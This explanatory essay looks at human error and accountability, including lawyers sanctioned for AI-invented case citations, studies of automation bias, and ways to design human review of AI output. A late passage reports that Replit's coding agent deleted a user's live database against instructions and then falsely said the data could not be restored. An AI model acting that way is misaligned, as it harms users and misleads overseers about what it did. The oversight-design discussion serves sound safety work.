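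A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA may still put the violation on the pilot's record. The protection applies only if the act was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the names attached.

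The system therefore covers most slips and lapses but not deliberate violations, which made up about half of the errors in one set of cockpit audits. It would not have protected a pilot in Vaught's position, because someone had died. It mainly collects reports of errors that ended harmlessly, like the United crew's. A similar system might have helped Murphey if other nurses had earlier taken a paralysing drug from a cabinet by mistake, noticed in time and reported it to someone who could change the cabinet.

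Pilots and others have sent NASA well over a million reports, which suggests that they trust the promise of immunity. But the total doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented, or how many of these people would have reported an error without it.

### Who decides what is reckless?

Many hospitals and airlines have adopted a policy called just culture, under which they punish reckless conduct but not honest errors. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped introduce it to American hospitals, proposed that managers console a person who makes an error, coach one who drifts into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and punish one who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk.

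It is hard to decide whether to penalize risky habits. Suppose a nurse skips the second check on a drug, as most of her colleagues do when the ward is short-staffed. Under the substitution test, a common guide, the question is whether another nurse with the same training would probably have done the same. The test protects her from blame for a habit the whole ward shares, but it also makes a dangerous shortcut easier to excuse as more people take it.

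Paradiso writes that health care organisations base their response to an error mostly on the harm it caused. A nurse who overrides a medication cabinet and takes a harmless drug by mistake may be spoken to privately, while one who makes the same mistake but takes a paralysing drug may be taken to court. If the response is meant to identify reckless people, it should not depend on this kind of luck.

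The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line matters more than where it lies. A hospital has an interest in blaming a nurse instead of its equipment, and a professional body may want to protect its members. A prosecutor may answer to voters and know little about nursing. In Vaught's case, Tennessee's nursing authorities first decided to take no action and later revoked her licence. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide, which requires knowingly ignoring a risk, and convicted her of the lesser crime of failing to notice a risk she should have noticed.

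However, Paradiso cites the anaesthetist Alan Merry's view that most prosecutions of health workers involve a violation rather than a pure error. If so, nurses who make simple slips may have less reason to fear prosecution than Vaught's case led them to believe, although an override that one person calls a violation may be normal practice for another.

### Does anyone deserve blame for a slip?

The jury's verdict raises the question of whether a person can deserve punishment for something they did not notice. Evidence about deterrence cannot settle this. In *Slips* (2013), the philosopher Santiago Amaya treats a slip as a failure of performance, in which a person wants to do the right thing and knows how, but does something else. Slips are a difficulty for theories that base blame on ill will or indifference, because a slip need not reveal either. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial may care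 deeply about her patient.

Some legal theorists conclude that the criminal law should not punish people who cause harm because they forgot a danger. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that only someone who consciously takes an unjustified risk deserves punishment. A person who has forgotten a danger cannot decide to remember it, because they are unaware at that moment that there is anything to remember.

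Defenders of liability for negligence reply that awareness is the wrong test. In a 1961 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people can justly be punished for failing to think about what they are doing if they have the normal capacity to do so and a fair opportunity to use it. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A long dispute there makes her forget the dog, which collapses from the heat. Most people think she is to blame, although she loves the dog and never chose to put it at risk. Amaya himself, with John Doris in *No Excuses* (2015), argues that the usual excuses fit slips badly, since nobody forces people to slip and they know what they should be doing.

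Hart's test depends on what "capacity" means. A nurse who reads 999 labels in 1,000 correctly is clearly able to read labels, but it is much less clear that she was able to read the thousandth correctly when a trainee was asking her questions and a search of the cabinet had just failed to find the drug. The research on attention and memory supports her excuse if her attention had reached its limit, but not if she could easily have looked again.

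A court can also order someone to pay damages for a slip without claiming that they deserve to suffer. Civil negligence law compensates victims, and an insurer or employer can pay. Prison and a criminal record are harder to justify as compensation.

### Penalties and the four types of error

| Type of error | What a penalty can change | What it leaves unchanged | How it can increase harm |
|---|---|---|---|
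| Slip | Earlier choices, such as getting enough sleep or storing similar vials apart | A failure of attention at the moment of acting | People hide slips that hurt nobody, so the hazard remains |
| Lapse | Whether people use checklists and reminders | A failure of memory that the person does not notice | People claim to have completed a step that they forgot |
| Mistake | Willingness to train, ask for advice or take more time | Knowledge the person lacks, or misleading instruments | People order needless tests or refuse difficult cases |
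| Violation | The decision to break a rule, especially if they are likely to get caught | Shortcuts that people need to get the work done | People conceal shortcuts that managers ought to know about |

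## Does making people answerable for an AI system's output lead them to catch its errors?

Court filings written with AI are a good test of whether being answerable for errors makes people check for them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent court cases or quotations, errors known as hallucinations. American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for everything in it, whatever tool produced it, and lawyers already answer for these errors in public. Lawyers can catch invented cases and quotations without special skill if they take the time to look up and read the cited cases.

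### Invented cases in court

The first famous example was a 2023 injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In a blog post about the database, also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would "inoculate" other professionals against the same mistake, a hope he had come to think was naive.

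Charlotin's database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the later version. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

People who represent themselves in court may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. If they cite one, they have made what Reason calls a mistake, and a penalty they have never heard of cannot correct it. Lawyers have a duty to read the cases they cite and can lose their licence if they don't, so their errors are better evidence about the effect of penalties.

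### Three filings in New York

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a New York lawyer, filed a brief for Affable Avenue, which a toy maker had accused of trademark infringement. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman did not, so MacMull told the judge.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* that she then ordered Feldman to explain why she should not sanction him. His reply attributed a sentence from a law firm's website to the Avianca decision. In July she warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from checking that his cases existed. Three weeks later he filed another brief citing a case that did not exist. He had meant to cite a real case that he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

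Feldman had told MacMull he gave up one research service because of its price. Under oath, he said he could search the main legal databases at a bar association's library but "didn't have the time" to go there before filing the first brief. Instead he ran the brief through AI programs three times, and he never checked the citations himself. Failla found much of his account incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and then failed to verify them.

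In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the fake citations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). She wrote that Feldman was "not dissuaded by Court orders or the threat of sanctions", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

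The case supports the weak form of the thesis, since Feldman cited another invented case while waiting for a hearing on the earlier ones. But it doesn't test the heaviest penalty, because Failla didn't warn him that his client, Affable, might lose by default until after he had filed the last false citation. That loss also fell on Affable, which might have to sue him to recover anything. And one lawyer's repeated errors can't show how many other lawyers started checking their citations after reading about the case.

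### Are the fines too small?

In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. Judge John Bush's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs they had filed in three related appeals. Bush argued that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", because courts kept seeing cases like this one.

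Earlier penalties had not deterred these two lawyers. Tennessee's Supreme Court had publicly censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour, and a lower federal court suspended Irion for five years while the pair were working on these appeals. Bush concluded that they had knowingly pursued meritless claims to harass the city and drain its resources, which is far from an honest error. They also may not have used AI. They refused to answer when the court asked, and according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the judges made no finding on the matter.

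The steady stream of cases is weaker evidence than Bush suggests that the fines are too small. Charlotin's figures showed an eightfold increase in cases in one year (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Lawyers and the public were also using AI much more. If the number of filings written with AI had grown tenfold that year, the share containing a detected hallucination would have fallen by a fifth. Nobody knows the number of such filings, so the database cannot show whether lawyers are becoming more or less careful.

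The count also depends on how hard people look. Charlotin includes only cases in which a court discussed the use of AI, and he relies partly on readers to send them in. As judges and opposing lawyers learn to look for invented cases, they will find more of them even if lawyers cite no more of them than before.

The number of lawyers' cases may be growing more slowly. At the rate of the first nine months or so, there would be about 465 in 2026, a little more than twice as many as in 2025, after a nearly fifteenfold increase the year before. Sanctions might have contributed to the slowdown, but so might better AI models or the delay before new decisions reach the database.

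The typical penalty is also much smaller than Feldman's. Vaquill found a payment in 158 of the 587 lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. If a lawyer needed five minutes to find each of 60 cases and read the relevant page, checking them all would take five hours, worth $2,875 at the $575 hourly rate that Failla accepted as reasonable for MacMull's side of the dispute. A lawyer who cared only about money and could not bill a client for the time would gain only $125 by checking, even if not checking were certain to lead to a $3,000 payment.

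Most lawyers can bill for the time, and most care about their clients and reputation. But if some weigh the risk this way, Becker's formula suggests making detection more likely as well as raising the fines. Failla's order to pay the lawyer who exposed Feldman may make detection more likely, because it gives opponents a reason to look for errors.

Some courts also reduce the penalty for lawyers who admit what happened. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers more reason to disclose an error that someone has already noticed than one that nobody has seen.

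### A broken rule or misplaced trust?

Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's AI task force, has little sympathy for these lawyers. "Just do your job and read the cases," he told the news agency AFP. On this view, the failure is a violation, meaning that the lawyer knows the duty, can carry it out and chooses not to. Feldman's decision to skip the library fits this description well, and no limit on his attention or memory forced it.

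Penalties can deter violations, so Schlegel's view gives some reason for optimism about sanctions. But he also told AFP that too many lawyers still do not understand what the technology gets wrong. A lawyer who believes the citations are real has made a mistake, and may see no need to check them.

In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft, which Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The lawyer had broken the rule that he must check his filings, but he had also believed the corrected version was accurate, shortly after seeing proof that the first one wasn't. Feldman likewise used AI to check what AI had written.

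A product designed for lawyers is easier to trust. Some legal research tools look up real documents before answering, which should make them more reliable than an ordinary chatbot, but they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In an April 2026 Sixth Circuit case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the publisher that owns the Westlaw legal database.

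Responsibility can also become diluted when several people share it. In June 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock of Mississippi fined four lawyers from both sides of a case a total of $8,000 for AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. She barred two of them from her district for two years and warned against local lawyers acting as a "rubberstamp" for others' work. Someone who signs a colleague's brief may assume that the colleague has checked it, while the colleague may expect the signer to check it.

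### Experiments on accountability

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though better evidence is available.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors of omission and commission in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to report a problem or gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Students whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission (missing a problem the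 aid didn't report) and commission (following a contradicted instruction) than students who were not accountable.

This is good evidence against the strong form of the thesis. Having to answer for their work made the students check the machine more carefully, even though they had no careers at stake. They still made some errors.

In an earlier simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some airline pilots accountable for how they used the automation had no significant effect on their performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

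The difference may arise because airline pilots already answer to their employer and the regulator, and expect to die if they crash, so an experimenter can give them little more reason to be careful. A student in a laboratory starts with almost no reason to be careful, so even a mild demand for an explanation has an effect. The effort model predicts this pattern, since the first increase in a penalty reduces errors much more than later ones do. However, the study of pilots was small and could have missed a modest benefit.

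In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse, depending on its form. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants an accurate answer, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, while those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend their decision, as Feldman did in his shifting explanations to Failla.

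Lawyers filing in court work under most of these conditions. Judges are well informed and want accurate citations, and lawyers know before they start writing that they must be able to justify what they file. But participants in an accountability experiment expect someone to question them, whereas a busy lawyer may expect, often correctly, that nobody will look up the cases.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

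Checking whether a legal case exists is simple, but much of the work people now delegate to AI is harder to check. For example, AI agents can write, run and revise a program with little help, and a person then decides whether to accept the result.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote a function for each task. Participants could then read, change or test the code, or ask the agent about it, before handing it over.

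In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed a set of automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right.

Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

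Most of them had done some checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero. The table shows how far participants got with the 43 defects they did not fix.

| How far the participant got | Defects not fixed |
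|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a risk relevant to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

A threat of punishment would probably help most with the six defects in the first row, because those participants made no further effort. It might also help with the 23 in the second row, if the participants knew what else to test. In the other 14 cases, participants had already looked for the right kind of problem and needed either a better idea of what could go wrong or more skill.

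Programming knowledge seems to have made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, but repairing it also took time. They also paused longer in their typing when they fixed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore reward those who missed defects.

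Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defect more often, though they were no more likely than before to go beyond the automatic checks. Seeing their own errors may have helped, but so may practice on the first three tasks. The feedback did little to change their confidence, which remained high whether or not they had found the defect.

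The effect of seeing the agent fail may have worn off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after code that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

One participant said the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would have checked a high-stakes task more thoroughly. Nobody risked losing a job over the code, and the researchers did not vary the stakes, so the study cannot show how much a penalty would have helped. But the study may also make oversight look easier than it is, because four of the six tasks began with faulty code. Someone who oversees a more reliable agent will see fewer defects, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

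### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors have more training than most of these programmers, but they can also be misled. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice free of deliberate errors, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

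Doctors given the sound advice scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 73% for those given the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small, and the researchers released it as a preprint, before peer review. The version of ChatGPT they used is now outdated, but this matters less than it would in a test of the AI's accuracy, because the researchers chose the errors. Newer systems may make fewer errors, and doctors may then be even less inclined to look for them.

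Experience offers some protection against an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

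These radiologists did well with correct suggestions partly because the suggestions gave them the answer, so not all of the drop in accuracy with incorrect suggestions came from failing to use what they knew. But even the most experienced group, who would normally check such work, were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was incorrect.

In both studies the doctors knew they were taking part in research, and no patient could be harmed. A doctor who might face a lawsuit could check the AI's advice more carefully. But if the doctor expects a court to ask why they overruled a machine that turned out to be right, agreeing with it may seem safer. Lerner and Tetlock's review gives some reason to expect this, since people often adopt the view they think their audience will find easiest to accept.

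### Losing the skill to check

Using AI may gradually weaken the skill people need to catch its errors. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that when a machine does the routine work, people supervise it but get less of the practice they need to take over when it fails. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

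In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss among doctors. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

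Before they began using AI during colonoscopies, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that continuous use of AI might have made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it.

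Other researchers questioned whether the AI was to blame. The study was observational, so patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, who studies AI in medicine at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors. Even with the AI's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is below the rate before the AI was introduced. A change in the patients or the workload would explain that more easily than a loss of skill.

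Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the AI to highlight something, in which case a reminder or a reason to concentrate might quickly restore their performance. If they had become worse at recognising adenomas, they would need practice without the AI, and a greater fear of being sued would not replace that practice.

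## How should oversight of AI work be designed if reviewers will keep making errors?

An organisation that relies on people to review an AI system's work can plan for the reviewers' errors, as nuclear engineers plan for those of reactor operators. Suppose an insurance company's AI system writes 1,000 letters a day telling customers whether the company will pay their claims, and 1% of them, or ten letters, give the wrong decision. One reviewer reads every letter before it goes out and misses 30% of the wrong ones, so three wrong decisions reach customers each day. People missed the same share of rare tools in Jeremy Wolfe's simulated baggage check.

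The company could threaten the reviewer with dismissal. If the threat helped as much as filming helped the students who searched for rare tools, it would prevent about one miss in twelve, or one wrong letter every four days. A stronger threat might prevent more, but she would still have only 29 seconds for each letter in an eight-hour day.

The table compares this arrangement with some others. The automatic check in the last two rows removes 80% of the wrong letters before anyone reads them.

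| Arrangement | Wrong letters left for people to find | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 3 |
| Two reviewers whose misses are independent | 10 | 0.9 |
| Two reviewers whose misses correlate at 0.5 | 10 | 1.95 |
| Automatic check, then one reviewer who misses 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Automatic check, then one reviewer who misses 50% | 2 | 1 |

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers' misses are independent, the second catches 70% of the three wrong letters that the first one missed, and 0.9 a day go out. In practice, a fault that is hard for one person to see is often hard for another. If each reviewer misses a share $m$ of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of $r$, the chance that both miss a fault is

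$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

The correlation is 0 if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. With a miss rate $m$ of 0.3 and a correlation $r$ of 0.5, both miss 19.5% of the faults, or 1.95 letters a day. The second reviewer then prevents about one wrong letter a day, compared with about two if their misses were unrelated.

In breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which pairs of people who searched the same images together missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone. That result casts doubt on the method. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, report that another experiment found a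 benefit, so the evidence is mixed.

Reviewers may also relax when they know that someone else will look. Suppose each misses 45% of the faults instead of 30%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, about 3.3 wrong letters go out each day, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second should help, since the second then has nothing to copy. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The company could also give its reviewers different jobs, so that one compares the letter with the policy while the other decides the claim from the customer's file. A second AI system would be cheaper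 than a second person, but it may miss the same faults if it shares the first system's weaknesses.

Two reviewers could instead read 500 letters each, with 58 seconds per letter. This would catch more errors than having both read everything if the extra time cut each reviewer's miss rate below 19.5%. The company would have to try both arrangements to find out.

### Planted faults

A company knows only about the faults that someone finds. If its reviewer catches seven wrong letters in a day, it cannot tell whether she missed three or thirty. It can estimate her miss rate by planting letters that it knows are wrong. If it plants 50 in a day and she misses 15, her miss rate is probably between 19% and 44%. After 20 days with the same results, the range narrows to between 27% and 33%.

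Many countries already require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of real bags. When an officer spots one, the system immediately tells them it was a test. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Without planted targets, they missed 32% of the real ones. When the researchers mixed 50 displays that always contained a target into 150 ordinary ones, the students missed 24%. The same improvement would reduce the insurance company's wrong letters from 3 a day to about 2.3.

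Eye-tracking suggested why. The students never looked at 12.5% of the targets, down from 17.8%, but they were about as likely as before to look straight at a target and fail to recognise it. They looked sooner at letters that resembled the targets they had seen most often, without searching more of the display.

Planting errors may only help reviewers find the kinds of error that are planted. In another experiment, with 160 students, some saw planted targets of only one kind, either all Ts or all Os. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. If the insurance company plants letters with wrong sums, its reviewer may learn to spot wrong sums and still overlook a misread policy. Planting a mixture would help, because students improved a little even on a letter that made up only a fifth of the planted targets, but the company cannot include kinds of error that nobody has thought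 of.

Chen and Howe hoped that planted faults could replace the second radiologist. They had one person look at each image and used the time saved to show extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In two small experiments with volunteers, this method led people to report more real targets than double screening did, but probably also more false ones. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in sensitivity and could not recommend a trial in clinics. Planted faults may still be useful, because one reader with them did about as well as two readers without them, though the single reader spent longer on each image before declaring it clear.

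Planted faults can also do harm. A reviewer who misses 15 of them a day would send 15 deliberately wrong letters to customers unless the company reliably intercepted them. And if the company punishes her for each one she misses, she may start rejecting sound letters to be safe.

### Checklists

A checklist guards against lapses because the reviewer no longer has to remember each step. The best-known evidence comes from *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009), which studied eight hospitals in eight cities before and after they introduced a 19-item list. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

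In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Their hospitals also volunteered, trained their staff and had more deaths to prevent. Ontario hospitals had to report publicly whether they used the list, but a team could tick the boxes without stopping to talk. The Ontario figures are also compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth. A checklist probably helps when people use it to check something and does little when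 they recite it, as the airline captain did when he answered "On" about a switch that was off.

With a list of five questions, the insurance reviewer would have to give 5,000 answers a day, with less than six seconds for each. The list can also prevent only some of her errors. If she misses one wrong letter a day because she forgot to open the policy and two because she misunderstood it, a reminder to open it would help her catch at most one of the three.

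### Automatic checks

A computer can easily check whether a policy number exists, whether the sums add up and whether a letter quotes the policy accurately. If these checks remove eight of the ten wrong letters, the reviewer has only two left to find. She may miss a larger share of them because wrong letters are now rarer, about one in 500 instead of one in 100. But even if she missed both, the company would send two wrong letters a day instead of three. Of the measures considered so far, this one depends least on her staying alert.

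However, the two that remain may be the most serious. A program can catch a wrong sum more easily than an unfair reading of a policy. Reviewers may also take a passed check as proof that the output is right. Some people overseeing the coding agent did this even though the instructions had warned against it.

AI systems can now do some of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, most of them engineers, about how they review code changes. About four in five had used AI for reviewing. Most respondents who answered questions on its effects said it had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it did not find it easier to keep up with the code they had to review. This may be because people turn to AI when they already have too much to review.

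### Limits on volume

AI can produce work faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling completed code changes per engineer. When the company reached the target in April 2026, its developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

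The human reviewers coped by reviewing a smaller share of changes, down from 89% to 68%, and commenting on a smaller share, down from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they followed AI-written changes with repairs no more often than with new features. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warned that these measures miss many defects. The human reviews may not have been catching much, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same problems instead.

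Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be under strain. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Many more respondents said that reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more frequent than said it had become less frequent. One engineer described colleagues who "want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer.

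*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half after early 2024 in public AI research projects. Comments also fell on changes with no detectable sign of AI use, so the cause may be a general shortage of attention.

None of this research tested a limit on volume, and a badly designed limit could make matters worse. Suppose the insurance company tells its reviewer to read only 200 letters a day, chosen at random, and sends the other 800 unread. She has 2.4 minutes for each letter and misses only 10% of the wrong ones. But on average only two of the wrong letters are among her 200 and eight are among the unread 800, so about 8.2 wrong letters go out each day.

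The limit has to apply to what the company sends as well as what she reads. If it sends only the 200 letters she has read, an average of 0.2 wrong letters go out each day, or one in every 1,000 sent, compared with three in every 1,000 before. The other 800 customers wait unless the company hires four more reviewers. Alternatively, the company could give her the 200 riskiest letters and send the rest unread. If those 200 contained eight of the ten wrong letters, about 2.8 wrong letters would go out each day, hardly better than having her skim all 1,000.

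### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. To prevent this, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that reviewers record their own view before seeing the system's recommendation. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a judge who writes down their reasoning on a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score, and then has to reconcile the two if they differ.

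Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals with an AI system's help. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw its advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when the system gave its answer with an explanation. People least liked the designs that helped them most, which may discourage companies from selling such designs.

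The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the work the AI was supposed to save. Nobody can decide 1,000 insurance claims in a day, so an insurer might reserve this method for the 20 largest claims, or use it on a random sample to learn how often its reviewer and the AI disagree. It suits a question with a short answer, such as a diagnosis, much better than a long legal brief or a program. It also fails if the AI detects something no human can see, such as a faint pattern in a scan, because the doctor has no view of their own to record.

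### Actions that someone can undo

Some wrong letters will go out whatever the company does, so it should also limit the damage they cause. It could hold each refusal for a week and invite the customer to object before the decision becomes final. If customers spot half of the three wrong letters sent each day, only 1.5 a day do lasting harm. When a fault repeats, the company can gain much more by trying each new version of the AI on a few customers first. If a new version misreads a common policy, the company could catch the fault after 100 letters instead of 10,000.

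An accident in July 2025 shows the value of being able to undo an AI agent's actions. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out and had told it to make no more changes. A more attentive user would have had little chance to stop the deletion, which was over before Lemkin knew about it. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit then began separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that customers depend on.

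Many systems instead require a person to approve each risky step. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop reading them. If a reviewer receives 100 requests a day and only two of the steps could do lasting harm, those two requests look like the other 98. It would be better to let the agent take the 98 reversible steps and require approval only for the other two.

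Undoing an action requires someone to notice the harm in time. A customer who receives a wrong refusal may believe it and never object. Nobody can take back an injection or a leaked medical record. Little direct research has examined how much staged actions reduce harm from AI, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other fields.

### Correcting the system as well as the letter

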